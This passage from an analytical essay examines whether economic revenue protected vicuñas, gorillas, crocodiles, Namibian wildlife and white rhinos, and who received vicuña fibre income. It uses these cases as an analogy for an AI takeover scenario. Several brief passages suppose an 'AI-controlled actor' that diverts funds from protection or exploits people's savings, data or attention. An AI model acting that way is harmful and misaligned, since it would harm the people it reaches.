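Fibre income may matter more for maintaining vicuña populations than it did for restoring them. Camelid specialists at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) credit the treaties, the trade ban and the reserves for the first stage of recovery, and say that community use has helped since. IUCN's *Poaching of Vicuña and the Illegal Commercialization of its Fiber* reports that poachers killed at least 3,289 vicuñas in Bolivia between 2008 and 2013, after legal sales had begun. The specialists suspect that where communities earn little from legal shearing, illegal hunting pays better.

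The protection also has to continue. IUCN's *Return to the annual frequency of the ordinary and technical meetings* (2025) cites an assessment that the species could again be threatened across its whole range within ten years if conservation ended. Continued protection takes money, which fibre sales could provide if enough of the income reaches the people who guard the animals.

### Gorillas with daily guards and gorillas without

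Mountain gorillas live in two forests. One covers the Virunga Massif, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) meet, and the other is Bwindi–Sarambwe, on the border between Uganda and the DRC. Some Virunga groups are habituated, meaning people have visited them so often that they behave normally with humans nearby. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) compared these gorillas with the unhabituated ones over the four decades to 2008.

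Rangers patrolled the whole forest and removed snares, which benefited every gorilla. By the end of the study, each habituated group also had its own team of field staff who stayed with it during daylight, and vets treated its members for life-threatening injuries and illnesses. Many gorillas switched between the habituated and unhabituated categories because staff habituated new groups or animals moved between groups, so Robbins and colleagues corrected for these transfers before calculating growth.

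Habituated gorillas increased by 4.1% a year, while unhabituated gorillas declined by 0.7% a year. The habituated gorillas did better in all five intervals between censuses.

Vets treated habituated gorillas 112 times, mostly for snare wounds and respiratory disease. If every treated gorilla had died, the habituated population's growth rate would have been 2.2%. Veterinary care therefore explains at most 1.9 points of the 4.8-point gap in growth rates between the two populations, or about 40%. Robbins and colleagues found that differences in food supply and group size had no significant effect on breeding, and that chance alone produced much smaller gaps in simulations. They attribute the rest of the gap mainly to daily monitoring, which protected gorillas from poachers.

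The study compares gorillas under close protection with gorillas under ordinary protection, whoever paid for it, so it does not isolate the effect of tourism income. The habituated groups, which grew while the others declined, included some that the Karisoke Research Center had habituated for science, and these had guards and vets too. The habituated groups were not a random sample, and *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif* notes that differences in vegetation may also have affected growth.

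Tourism and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) paid for most of the field staff in the Virungas, which had more than 50 staff per 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the global average. In Rwanda, nearly 20,000 tourists visited habituated gorilla groups in 2008 and brought the park service about $8 million. Robbins and colleagues say that the NGO money was especially important during armed conflict, presumably because few tourists visit a war zone. This is a serious weakness of relying on tourism, since gorillas most need guards during war.

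The researchers think tourism gave gorillas some protection during the fighting, although militias still shot fifteen habituated gorillas. They believe losses were far lower than they would otherwise have been because local people avoid eating gorillas and all sides recognised the value of tourism.

Drago and Laine suggest that states would keep investing in everyone to cultivate a few productive people. The unhabituated gorillas are relevant to this because they lived in the same small forest as the famous groups and benefited from patrols that tourism helped to fund. Robbins and colleagues think that such patrols prevented a severe decline, but they weren't enough for the population to grow. The unhabituated gorillas benefited much less than the closely watched ones.

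Growth has continued since the study. The Virunga population grew by about 3–4% a year between 2003 and 2016, almost entirely in habituated groups, according to *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas*. Virunga National Park's *A recent survey shows continued growth among the world's last remaining population* gives the last complete total as 1,063 mountain gorillas, 604 in the Virungas and 459 in Bwindi–Sarambwe. IGCP's *Landmark census of great apes in Bwindi, Uganda launched* (2025) announced a new count in Bwindi–Sarambwe.

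In Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), a Ugandan wildlife official said that preliminary data showed a further increase in the gorilla population, though the final results were still pending. The official partly credited the share of trekking revenue that goes to neighbouring communities, which invest it in livelihood projects. The official thinks this makes them less likely to see gorillas as a threat. That may well be true, but showing it would require a comparison with similar communities that got no share.

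Grauer's gorilla, the other subspecies of eastern gorilla, gives a rough idea of what can happen with weaker protection. Its numbers in eastern DRC fell by about 60% in some 20 years, to fewer than 7,000, though it also faced mining, insecurity and the loss of its forests. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) describes experts' estimates of how both subspecies fare with and without conservation. The experts judged that mountain gorillas' gains could quickly reverse if protection stopped. The assessment covers conservation as a whole, including law enforcement, vets and cooperation across borders, so it can't show how much tourism income contributed.

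### Crocodiles returned after the hunting ban

Saltwater crocodiles ought to be a better test of revenue than gorillas, since fewer people are fond of an animal that can eat them.

*Translocation, genetic structure and homing ability* recounts that the Northern Territory of Australia protected its depleted crocodile population in 1971 and monitored the recovery intensively. Queensland protected its crocodiles in 1974, and they have also recovered. *Implications of past and present genetic connectivity for management* puts Queensland's population at 20,000 to 30,000, not counting hatchlings. The Northern Territory's legal trade in eggs and skins came later, so it can't have started the recovery there, and the hunting ban is the obvious explanation.

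The trade may have helped people tolerate the growing number of crocodiles. Crocodiles turn up in coastal areas where people live, and the authorities remove them from around towns. A landholder with crocodiles in the river faces a risk and gets little in return unless somebody pays for the eggs. That risk grew with the crocodile population, and income from eggs could have kept landholders from demanding a cull.

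Population counts probably can't show whether animal populations rose because the animals earned money. *Home Range Utilisation and Long-Range Movement of Estuarine Crocodiles* reports that density in some rivers has been stable for 10 to 20 years, perhaps because large males keep smaller rivals out, although the total weight of crocodiles has kept rising. Such a river might hold the same number of crocodiles with or without an egg trade. A better test would compare how landholders treat crocodiles in places with and without egg income, or follow what they do if the income stops.

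### Namibia's communal conservancies

A Namibian conservancy is an area of communal land whose residents have rights to the benefits from its wildlife. Community schemes began in 1991, a 1996 law formalized conservancies, and by the end of 2013 there were 79, covering 19.4% of the country's land. Tourism and hunting operators pay the conservancies fees and employ residents. *Effects of Community-Based Natural Resource Management on Household Welfare in Namibia* (Riehl, Zerriffi and Naidoo, 2015) cites dramatic increases in wildlife, such as the spread of lions in the northwest. It also reports that people who once saw wild animals as a threat to their livelihoods came to take pride in them.

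Namibia's conservancies come close to the conditions in Child's hypothesis because the people on the land gained both rights and income. This also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the income. Wildlife had declined in the 1970s and 1980s because of heavy hunting, war, drought and local people's lack of rights. Namibia became independent in 1990, a year before the first community schemes, so peace and community management began at almost the same time. Even a perfect comparison with land outside the conservancies would measure only the combined effect of the rights, the local committees and the revenue.

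Riehl and colleagues did build comparison groups, but for households. They used national surveys from 2000, which covered 429 households in 13 conservancies, and 2006/07, which covered 581 households in 22 conservancies. For one comparison group, they matched each conservancy household with a similar one elsewhere, based on characteristics such as family size, education, language, rainfall and distance from main roads. They compared how the two groups changed between the surveys.

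The results were mixed. Ownership of bednets, which protect against malaria, was twice as likely to increase in conservancy households, but children's school attendance was 45% less likely to increase. The results for wealth were inconclusive. The surveys interviewed different households each time and covered only the programme's first decade, so the study could easily have missed modest or slow effects. But Child's hypothesis is harder to believe if households barely noticed the benefit.

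Riehl and colleagues report that residents are also unhappy with how conservancies share out their benefits, and with promised clinics, schools and water points that critics say had not materialised. *Participatory co-learning for human–wildlife coexistence* looked at three conservancies between two national parks in Namibia, where elected committees collect and distribute the money from trophy hunting and tourist lodges. Conflict with wildlife is still among the most common threats to people's livelihoods there. An elephant that brings in money for the committee can still eat a family's maize, and the family may care more about losing the crop than about the committee's income.

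Tanzania has larger controlled studies. *A quasi-experimental study of impacts of Tanzania's wildlife management areas* compared 24 villages inside these areas with 18 statistically matched villages outside them. The households interviewed came from a wealth ranking of 13,578 households. *Impacts of Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (Pailler, Naidoo and colleagues, 2015) used national data to compare changes in wealth, food security and child health under different forms of community management.

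Like the Namibian study, these measure what happened to people. The same design would work for animals. Researchers would count them before and after a scheme began, both on the scheme's land and on similar land outside it, with equally good patrols in both places. If numbers rose faster on the scheme's land, revenue would be much more likely to be the cause.

### How well each case isolates the revenue

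The cases appear here in order, starting with the one that best separates revenue from bans, guards and donations.

| Case | Order of events | Best available comparison | Likely effect of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuñas | Bans, reserves and donor-funded guards, then fibre sales many years later | Four countries that began selling at different times, and Chile's counts from before any sales | Did not start the recovery; may have reduced poaching and won vicuñas more tolerance |
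| Saltwater crocodiles | Hunting ban, then trade in eggs and skins | Recovery in two jurisdictions after legal protection | Did not start the recovery; may have made landholders more tolerant |
| Mountain gorillas | Patrols, vets, tourism and donations overlapped for decades | Closely guarded groups and other groups in the same forest | Paid for part of the guarding |
| Namibian conservancies | Peace, rights and revenue arrived within a few years | Matched households, but no matched wildlife populations | Plausible, but impossible to separate from peace and new rights |

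The gorilla study has the best design of these studies, but it ranks third because it measures the effect of guards and vets rather than of the money gorillas earned. The crocodile case ranks higher only because the order of events is clear.

Vicuñas and crocodiles recovered under protective laws before they brought in legal income. Governments protected them when they earned little or nothing, whether out of concern for the species or in the hope of a later return. These recoveries therefore give little support to the idea that revenue alone would protect people. Revenue has worked better as a way to fund protection that somebody had already decided to provide. An AI-controlled actor that had made no such decision might spend the money on something else.

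## Why did populations with a price on them collapse?

An animal that earns money can still lose its protection if its income doesn't cover its upkeep, or if its body is worth so much that people would rather steal it than look after it. Clark described a slightly different case, in which an owner sells a healthy herd because other investments grow faster.

The southern white rhino has had both problems. Poachers wanted its horn, so owners had to pay for more guards, which helped make keeping rhinos unprofitable for many of them.

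### From fewer than 100 rhinos to about 20,000

By the late 1800s, colonial hunters had left no more than 50 white rhinos in South Africa, all in one reserve in Natal. This figure comes from the Scientific Authority of South Africa's *Non-detriment finding for Ceratotherium simum simum (southern white Rhinoceros)* (2024), an official assessment of whether trade harms the species. Researchers writing in The Conversation put the population at fewer than 100 in the 1920s and 20,000 in 2012.

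State reserves protected the surviving rhinos. By the 1960s Natal had enough to send some to other reserves and private land. South Africa introduced trophy hunting of white rhinos in 1968, and the Game Theft Act of 1991 formalised private ownership. Hunters paid so much that live rhinos became expensive too, and Mongabay reports that even landowners who offered no hunting could profit by breeding them for sale.

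The Scientific Authority says these incentives contributed significantly to the recovery. But Sam Ferreira, scientific officer of IUCN's African rhino group, told Mongabay that good biological management saved the rhino, and that this success made private ownership possible.

Population figures partly support Ferreira. The Scientific Authority says that South Africa has ten times as many white rhinos as it did in 1968, which implies there were about 1,400 then. The population had therefore grown at least fourteenfold since the 1920s, or by around 6% a year, before any trophy hunter paid for a rhino. Between 1991 and 2012, when private owners were buying and breeding rhinos, it grew by just over 7% a year.

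So revenue doesn't seem to have made the population grow much faster. But a population can't keep growing at 6% or 7% without more land, and private and communal owners provided about 18,000 square kilometres. Swanson's model predicts this effect, because landholders set aside land for an animal if its revenue covers the cost.

### The poaching wave

Poachers killed 13 white rhinos in South Africa in 2007 and 1,151 in 2014. Economists attribute the surge to rising incomes in Asia, where some people use the horn in traditional medicine. The worst losses were in Kruger National Park, which is run by the state and once held more than half of the world's white rhinos. The park lost 76% of its white rhinos in about a decade, according to the University of Helsinki's *At least half of Africa's rhinos are now in private hands*, while the number on private land rose steadily. By the end of 2023,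 private landowners held 61% of South Africa's white rhinos.

In 2020 poachers took 6% of Kruger's rhinos but only 0.5% of those on private ranches. The ranches also differed from Kruger in size and security spending, so the gap is weaker evidence that ownership protects animals than it looks. Kruger covers about 20,000 square kilometres, while the average private rhino property covers about 100 and is far easier to patrol. Private owners spent about R28,600 per rhino on security in 2017, more than three times the R8,600 that the national parks spent. Ownership may well explain why they were willing to spend so much. But we can't tell from these figures how well a private owner would have defended a park the size of Kruger, or how the state would have done with the ranchers' budget.

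Poaching has since declined. South Africa's environment department counted at least 12,531 white and 2,565 black rhinos at the end of 2025, 4.9% more in total than a year earlier (Bega, 2026, *SA’s rhinos population rises by nearly 5% in 2025*). Poachers killed 2.2% of the country's rhinos in 2025, below the 3.5% that the department estimates the population can sustain. They killed 230 in the first eight months of 2026, down from 248 in the same months of 2025.

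The longer trend is less encouraging, because the latest minimum is nearly 1,500 below the 13,991 white rhinos that the Scientific Authority counted at the end of 2023. Poachers killed 463 white rhinos in 2023, so poaching alone probably can't explain such a quick drop. Part of the drop may come from how officials count.

Dehorning seems to have helped. Staff sedate a rhino and saw off most of its horn, which leaves poachers less to steal. The Scientific Authority partly credits dehorning for the fall in incursions into Kruger, though it suspects that poachers moved to northern KwaZulu-Natal. If dehorning did reduce incursions, some rhinos became safer because they were worth less, the opposite of what "use it or lose it" suggests.

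### Why rhinos stopped paying for themselves

Private rhino owners now spend an average of about $150,000 a year each on security, according to the University of Helsinki. Meanwhile, the auction price of live white rhinos fell by 75% between 2010 and 2020, Stoddard reports in *John Hume's Platinum Rhino project has no viable business model*. The Scientific Authority gives average prices of R365,000 in 2009 and R150,000 in 2023.

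As rhino prices fell, herd growth covered less of a breeder's security costs. On a rough calculation, for a herd growing by 7% a year, the annual growth was worth about R25,500 per rhino at the 2009 price, nearly enough to cover the R28,600 that owners spent on guarding each rhino in 2017. At the 2023 price it was worth R10,500, so the owner had to find the other R18,100 from tourists, hunters or savings, before paying for feed, vets or land.

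CITES bans international trade in rhino horn, so poachers could get the high price for it but owners could not. The price therefore raised the cost of guarding a rhino without raising the legal income from one. Upkeep was a fixed number in the keep-or-replace rule, but for rhinos it depended on how much the animal was worth to a poacher.

The fall in prices also led to further falls. Breeders earn their income by selling calves to other owners, so when some owners leave the business, the rest have fewer customers. Speculation may also have accounted for some of the earlier price. In 2012, when people suggested that South Africa would propose legalising the horn trade, the average rhino price temporarily recovered.

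*Private rhino conservation* (Clements, Knight and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 171 private rhino owners in South Africa. Its 2018 estimate was that 28% were disinvesting, 57% were carrying on, mostly with ecotourism, and 15% were investing in more rhinos. So most stayed despite worsening finances. Hayley Clements told Mongabay that many of these landowners care mainly about conservation, but that "the money matters even if it's not the primary objective". Owners interested only in profit would presumably have left sooner.

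### John Hume's farm

John Hume was the largest of the investors. He started breeding rhinos in the early 1990s and built up a herd of about 2,000, roughly one in eight of the world's southern white rhinos. Because security costs depend on the length of fence and the area to patrol, he kept them at high density on 8,500 hectares of flat former farmland. Staff accounted for every animal twice a day and fed them in winter. They also kept fewer males than a wild herd would have, to get more calves and fewer fights. Poachers last struck the farm in March 2017.

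This produced rhinos and kept them alive, but it earned Hume hardly any income. The farm didn't cater to tourists or trophy hunters. His staff regularly trimmed and stored the horn, and he was counting on international trade in it being legalised. He estimated that he had spent $150 million over 30 years.

In April 2023 he put the farm and its animals up for auction at a starting price of $10 million, and nobody bid. Mongabay puts the running costs at $9,800 a day, or about $3.6 million a year. According to *No one wanted to buy 2,000 rhinos up for auction* (Maron, 2023), the auction documents put security alone at more than $425,000 a month, or $5.1 million a year. The figures conflict, but on either one a buyer would have spent another $10 million within about three years. Mongabay knew of at least one party interested mainly in the profits if horn became legal.

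African Parks, a conservation charity that manages 22 protected areas in 12 countries, rescued the herd by buying the farm in September 2023 for what it called a "small percentage" of the asking price. It kept the staff and the armed patrols, and plans to move all the rhinos to the wild within a decade. Safe destinations are hard to find, since many of the parks with room for rhinos have it because poachers killed the ones they had.

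The rhinos were worth less on the market than they cost to keep. African Parks bought and saved them anyway because it wanted rhinos to exist, whether for their own sake or for some other reason besides income. If every potential buyer had cared only about profit, the herd's future would have depended on whether someone would bet on legal horn sales.

### When tourists or hunters stop paying

Even tourism income that looks dependable can disappear everywhere at once, as it did for game farmers during the lockdowns of 2020. Stoddard reports that a drought had already hurt their profits by raising the price of feed. A lodge with no guests still has to pay its guards, and it can't easily sell animals to cover their wages when all the likely buyers have lost their guests too.

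Protection on private ranches nevertheless held up in 2020, when poachers took only 0.5% of their rhinos. Owners evidently kept paying for security for some time after the tourists left. But the lockdowns also restricted poachers' movements, and one year is too short to show what a longer closure would do. Owners can draw on savings for a while, especially if they expect the visitors back. An actor that expected the income never to return would not have that reason to keep paying for protection.

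A hunting ban would remove income permanently. Trophy hunts of white rhinos brought South African game farmers about $18 million from 2017 to 2022, or $3 million a year. That is about $350 a year for each of the 8,585 white rhinos on private land, roughly a sixth of what owners spent on guarding each one. Hunting income therefore doesn't cover the cost of guarding, but a ban would increase the shortfall. It would also lower the resale value of rhinos on farms that never offered hunts, because some of their buyers do. Owners whose land is too remote or plain for tourists would lose the most and would have good reason to switch to cattle.

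South Africa has restricted white rhino hunting without banning it. Before 2005, hunters shot about 36 to 70 white rhinos a year. By 2011 the average was 116, and many of the clients were "pseudo hunters", who probably wanted the horn rather than the trophy. The government tightened the rules in 2012, and the number shot fell to about 68 a year. The Scientific Authority notes that poaching then escalated.

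Closing a legal route to horn may have pushed some buyers towards poachers, but it probably doesn't explain most of the poaching. The new rules cut legal hunting by only about 50 rhinos a year, while poachers killed 1,151 in 2014. Poaching had also risen every year since 2007, well before the clampdown.

Kenya is a better example of a full ban. It has prohibited sport hunting since 1977, yet The Conversation reports that private landowners conserve 72% of the country's white rhinos. So a ban doesn't always drive owners away from wildlife, at least where tourists or donors will pay instead.

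### Should owners be allowed to sell the horn?

Selling horn would be the most direct way to make money from rhinos, and a South African court has brought it closer. Wicus Diedericks owns Rockwood, a reserve in the Northern Cape with more than 400 white rhinos. In 2023 officials refused him permission to export horns, and he went to court. He relied on a clause in CITES that lets people export products of a protected species with a simpler certificate if the animals were "bred in captivity" and not for commercial purposes.

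On 31 October 2025 the High Court in Kimberley ruled in his favour, and on 3 July 2026 it refused the government leave to appeal. If the decision stands, officials must authorise the export of about 500 horns to destinations including China, Vietnam, Japan and the United States (Stoddard, 2026, *High court dismisses appeal against rhino horn exports, reigniting hot-button issue*). The government has since taken the case to the Supreme Court, according to Born Free's *South African rhino horn ruling threatens global trade ban*.

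The judges held that Rockwood was "clearly aimed at conservation", as quoted in Daily Maverick, and accepted that Diedericks would spend the proceeds on looking after the rhinos. The government replied that he had previously submitted more than 100 applications to export horn commercially, Carnie reports in *‘Philanthropic’ hunter’s plan to sell rhino horns heads to Supreme Court*. The legal argument is hard to reconcile with the economic one. Diedericks qualifies for the exemption only if he doesn't breed rhinos as a business, whereas advocates of trade want rhinos to survive because they are profitable.

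Supporters of legal trade in rhino horn point out that horn, unlike ivory, grows back. Rockwood (2025) argues that owners can harvest it without harming the rhinos, and that many already trim it to deter poachers. South Africa has about 65 tons of horn in storage, 25 of them in private hands. Owners now pay to guard this horn and can't sell it abroad. Supporters say exports would shift profits "from poachers to protectors" (The Citizen, *Landmark court ruling*).

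They also have an economic argument. Studies have found that buyers of horn don't cut their purchases much when the price rises. If a 20% price rise reduced sales by only 10%, sellers would earn 8% more in total. Seizures and patrols that make horn scarcer can therefore increase the money in poaching. A large legal supply should reduce it, because the price would have to fall a long way before buyers took all the extra horn.

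That argument depends on demand staying the same after legalisation, and opponents think legalisation would bring in new buyers. *South African Court Ruling on Rhino Horn Exports Sets Off Alarm Bells*, by EIA, a campaign group that investigates wildlife crime, argues that legal trade would undo years of work to discourage people from buying horn. If enough people started buying it, the price might not fall. The same studies found that demand grows as people get richer, so a legal supply that meets today's demand might not meet demand in the next decade.

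Opponents also fear that criminals would pass off poached horn as farmed. Diedericks says that DNA tests can trace every horn to a particular animal, and South Africa keeps a DNA database of registered horns. But the database is useful only if customs officers and buyers in other countries check it. Thieves also took at least 712 horns from South African stockpiles in a single year, according to EIA. Some poachers work in the wildlife business themselves. *Groenewald case highlights challenges of prosecuting wildlife crime kingpins* (Bega, 2026) reports the conviction of a hunting safari operator in what it calls the world's largest investigation into rhino horn trafficking.

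Both sides cite the history of the ban. CITES prohibited international trade in rhino horn in 1977. EIA says that poaching subsided about 15 years later, once consumer countries had closed their domestic markets too. Advocates of trade point out that poachers killed thousands of rhinos after 2008, while the ban was still in force. Since the ban was in place both when poaching was low and when it was high, it can't by itself explain the difference. Demand and law enforcement must have mattered a great deal.

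South Africa's domestic trade in rhino horn has been legal again since 2015, but an online auction there attracted little interest. That suggests most of the demand is abroad, and EIA points out that China and Vietnam prohibit possession and trade. Even if a South African court allows exports, other countries can still refuse to let the horn in.

Legal exports would probably help owners who can't cover their costs, provided somebody could lawfully buy the horn. The effect of exports on poaching is much less certain. If demand grew, owners with guards and horns in a vault would earn more, but the extra poaching would happen mostly in large, thinly guarded parks. EIA also expects owners to "speed breed" rhinos for horn and treat them much like cattle.

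### When rarity itself raises the price

A rising price is most dangerous when scarcity pushes it higher. In the simplest hunting models, the last few animals are safe because they cost too much to find. Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues (2006) argued in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction* that this safeguard fails when people prize an animal for being rare, because the price can then rise enough to cover the cost of finding the last ones. They called this the anthropogenic Allee effect, after the ordinary Allee effect, in which a small population does badly because, for example, its members can't find mates.

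The model assumes open access. Hunters catch animals in proportion to the population x, so each animal costs c/(qx) to catch, where c is the cost of a unit of hunting effort and q measures how easily hunters find their quarry. At a fixed price p, hunting stops being profitable once the population falls to c/(pq), and the survivors can recover. But if the price rises faster than the cost as the animals become rarer, hunting becomes more profitable with every animal killed once the population is below a certain threshold.

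In the earlier example of catching costs, a fixed price of $1,000 left the last 50 animals alone. Suppose instead that the price starts at only $12.50 and quadruples whenever the population halves, while the cost of catching an animal doubles as before:

| Animals left | Cost of catching one | Price of one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50 | $12.50 |
| 500 | $100 | $50 |
| 250 | $200 | $200 |
| 125 | $400 | $800 |
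| 50 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

Hunters lose money and give up if there are more than 250 animals. If there are fewer, they make more on each one as the animals get rarer, and they keep hunting until none are left.

Holden and McDonald-Madden (2017), in *High prices for rare species can drive large populations extinct*, showed that the threshold doesn't reliably predict whether a population will collapse. Hunters don't all stop as soon as they lose money. A population of 300 already pursued by many hunters can fall below the threshold of 250 before enough of them quit, while a population of 200 with very few hunters may grow out of danger.

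They also found that a small minimum price can endanger a large population. Abundant animals are cheap to catch, so even a low guaranteed price attracts hunters. As the animals become scarcer, hunting starts to lose money, but the hunters leave too slowly, and the population may fall below the range in which it would have been safe. This result depends on the price rising steeply with rarity and on nobody controlling access to the animals.

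Sturgeon, the fish that produce caviar, are one of the best-studied cases. The Caspian Sea supplied about 90% of the world's caviar, and its sturgeon population fell by 90% in two decades. Prices rose as the stocks shrank. This fits the theory, but a smaller supply raises the price of anything people want, whether or not they value its rarity.

*Less is more* (Gault, Meinard and Courchamp, 2008) tested directly whether people prefer a product when they think it is rare. At three luxury receptions in Paris, the researchers offered 316 guests two samples of caviar, one labelled as coming from a rare species and the other from a common one. Both came from the same can. Of the 86% who preferred one of the samples, 70% chose the "rare" one. On average, the guests gave it 15.0 out of 20, compared with 13.4 for the "common" one. Shoppers in supermarkets near Paris, who didn't usually eat caviar,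 showed a similar preference.

The experiment is good evidence that a label can change how caviar tastes to people, but not that they would pay enough to fund the search for the last sturgeon. The Chinese bahaba, a fish whose swim bladder is a traditional medicine, comes closer to showing that buyers will fund such a search. Courchamp and colleagues report that in the 1990s fishermen caught fewer than half a dozen a year, less than 1% of the catch in the 1960s, yet 100 to 200 boats still pursued them. One large swim bladder had sold for $64,000 in the 1980s, enough to cover the cost of many trips that caught nothing.

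Protecting a species might even attract buyers by marking it as rare. Of 89 species with some recorded illegal trade that CITES moved to its strictest list, 23 showed a marked peak in that trade within a year of the change. Courchamp and colleagues took these peaks as a sign of this effect. But the stricter listing also makes previously legal trade illegal, which could produce a peak by itself.

The white rhino fits this theory less well than it might seem. Poaching rose sharply around 2008, when there were more white rhinos than at any time in the previous century, so rarity didn't start the increase. Rarity could still make poaching worse later if people hold horn as an investment and expect it to become scarcer.

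Gault and colleagues recommended banning all trade in wild sturgeon while encouraging fish farms. Farmed sturgeon have since largely replaced wild ones in the caviar trade, and the average price of caviar imported into the European Union fell from more than €400 a kilo in 2014 to just above €200 in 2017, according to *Exploring the Multifaceted Potential of Endangered Sturgeon*. This is encouraging for advocates of farmed horn, since a luxury product became cheaper as farms supplied more of it. But cheaper caviar doesn't show that the wild fish have recovered.

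### The same two failures among people

Like rhinos, people can stop covering their costs without becoming any less useful. If protecting each worker from fraud, cyberattacks or violence became much more expensive, a worker who earned as much as before could still become unprofitable. Like Hume's herd, such workers would then need someone who valued them for their own sake and could pay for their protection.

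Being valuable puts people in more danger when those who can exploit them have no stake in their future, as with poaching. A poacher gains nothing from next year's calf. An AI-controlled actor that can reach people's savings, data or attention for only a short time is in a similar position. If several such actors compete for the same people, any restraint by one leaves more for the others.

People are safest from this kind of exploitation when what makes them valuable can't be taken by force. A poacher can saw the horn off a dead rhino, but an engineer can exercise judgement on next year's problem only if they are still alive and reasonably willing to help.

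## Who ended up with the money?

Trade in a wild animal can bring in a lot of money while the people who live alongside the animal receive little of it. Exporters, officials, processors and village committees all handle the income first, and each can keep some. The vicuña trade is a useful case for tracing the money because its rules specify who should benefit. In the Vicuña Convention of 1979, the Andean governments agreed to use the animal for the benefit of the Andean population.

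### Lucanas and the $9,000 sweater

Lucanas, a Peruvian village of 2,700 people, carried out the first legal shearing under the new system in 1994, and the Italian fashion house Loro Piana has bought its fibre ever since. *The Vicuñas and the $9,000 sweater* (Rochabrun, 2024), a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, reports that Loro Piana sells a vicuña sweater for about $9,000, while the village receives about $280 for the same amount of fibre. The price paid to the village had fallen 36% in a decade while Loro Piana's prices kept rising. In a government-commissioned study in 2018, 80% of residents said they hadn't benefited from the trade.

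Serfor, Peru's wildlife agency, told Rochabrun that the trade "does not improve the quality of life of peasant community members". It added that some communities earn more from tourists who come to watch the shearing than from the fibre. Loro Piana disputes the study's conclusion and says it supports the local economy and protects the value of the fibre.

The village's income fell much further than the price did:

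| | 2012 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per kilo | $420 | $330 |
| Fibre sold | 1,877 kg | 460 kg |
| Village revenue | $788,526 | $151,974 |
| Revenue per resident (assuming 2,700 residents) | about $292 | about $56 |

Most of the loss came from selling less fibre. Even at the 2012 price, 460 kilos would have brought in only $193,000. Rochabrun found no clear reason for the fall in production. Low pay may have contributed, since it gives villagers less reason to turn out for a roundup.

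These figures also show that local leaders can bear only part of the blame. Peru's poverty line in 2018 was about $91 a month, or $1,092 a year. If the village had divided its 2022 revenue equally and spent nothing on the roundup, each resident would have received about 5% of that annual amount, or 10% if the price had been twice as high.

Communities receive 2–6% of the final product's value, according to a commonly cited estimate that Kasterine and Lichtenstein calculated from retail prices. A 135-gram scarf takes about 196 grams of raw fibre, because cleaning removes almost a third of the weight. At $423 a kilo, that fibre costs $83, which is 2.7% of the $3,111 price of Loro Piana's scarf and 6.1% of the $1,350 price of a scarf from Kuna, a Peruvian brand.

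The herders receive the same $83 in both cases, and their share of Kuna's price is higher only because its scarf is cheaper. The rest of the price covers spinning, weaving, shops and tax as well as profit, so a low percentage doesn't prove that anyone underpaid the village. Better evidence is that the price the village received fell while retail prices rose, and that the village had no other buyer.

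### One buyer and many sellers

Loro Piana says that in 1994 Peru and the Andean communities granted a consortium it headed exclusive rights to buy, process and distribute vicuña fibre. The communities also had a monopoly, because the National Vicuña Society negotiated for them and sold all their fibre in bulk. After Peru opened the market in 2002, more companies could buy fibre, but their agents dealt with communities one at a time.

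This probably helped the buyers more than the sellers. According to Kasterine and Lichtenstein, Loro Piana still bought 45–50% of Peru's fibre and its main rival, Incalpaca, another 20–25%. The sellers were hundreds of remote communities, many with little or no telephone or internet access, that didn't know what their neighbours were being paid. New buyers also struggled to enter the market because permits often arrived late, so a trader who had borrowed to buy fibre might miss the fashion season and be unable to repay the loan.

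Pier Luigi Loro Piana, who then ran the company with his brother, said in the early 2000s that if he skipped a year, "everything would fall apart" for the villagers, so he bought steadily at around $400 a kilo. The brothers sold the company to the luxury group LVMH in 2013, and by 2023 the Lucanas contract price was $280. The villagers had relied on one buyer's goodwill, and the contract gave them no way to hold later managers to it.

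The fall in Lucanas may not be typical. *Grupo Inca, dueña de Incalpaca, que tiene entre sus marcas a Kuna* (Inga Martínez, 2026) reports Incalpaca's claim that the price of vicuña fibre rose 20–25% in five years. But according to *Ayacucho busca revalorizar la fibra de vicuña y conservación* (Cordero Guillén, 2026), a national vicuña forum in Ayacucho, the region that includes Lucanas, put the falling price on its agenda for June 2026. Prices may differ between regions, or the two accounts may refer to different grades of fibre. Kasterine and Lichtenstein expected weak competition to lower prices, but they didn't measure whether Loro Piana sets the price or accepts it.

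### Who may shear a vicuña

In 1995 Peru gave Indigenous communities the exclusive right to shear vicuñas on their land. In September 2000, as his government collapsed, President Alberto Fujimori decreed that companies could shear vicuñas on their own property too. Rochabrun found that Alfonso Martinez, who headed the government office regulating the trade, had pushed for the change and called it "indispensable" in a memo. Martinez then left government and set up a company that acted as an intermediary between communities and buyers. In 2007 Loro Piana hired him to run its Peruvian operation.

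Loro Piana bought 2,000 hectares near Lucanas for $160,000 and proposed a fence around the land so that nobody else could shear the vicuñas there. The government approved the company's shearing application in 2010 and agreed to supply some vicuñas. This made Loro Piana the first company that could obtain vicuña fibre without paying a community for it.

The price in Lucanas fell as this herd grew. The timing alone doesn't prove that the herd caused the fall, and 2,000 hectares can supply only a small part of what Loro Piana buys. But a buyer with some fibre of its own can wait longer in a negotiation, and the village had no other buyer.

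Official paperwork also helps larger companies. Kasterine and Lichtenstein list 13 steps of permits, records and inspections between the registration of a community's vicuña committee and the export certificate. These checks make it harder to sell fibre from poached animals, but some small communities find them so difficult that they pay a company called Almar to do the shearing and fill in the forms. Almar also buys fibre, so these communities rely on a potential customer to get their product to market.

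### Machines and a brand

Raw fibre contains coarse hairs that someone has to remove. A woman working by hand eight hours a day cleans about 30 grams, so a kilo takes her more than a month and earns her $75. The work strains the eyes, and the dust can damage the lungs. Hand cleaning also adds little to the price. In 2017 Peru's exporters got $355–420 a kilo for raw fibre and $400–450 for fibre that workers had partly cleaned by hand.

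Fully dehaired fibre sold for $1,350–1,450 a kilo. Producing a kilo takes about 1.45 kilos of raw fibre, which would have cost $515–610, so dehairing more than doubled the value. Dehairing on a large scale takes expensive machines, which no Andean community had when Kasterine and Lichtenstein wrote in 2018. A village with such a machine would still need spinners, weavers and wealthy customers who recognised its label. Loro Piana has all of these, so it depends less on any particular village than the village depends on it.

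### The village bank account

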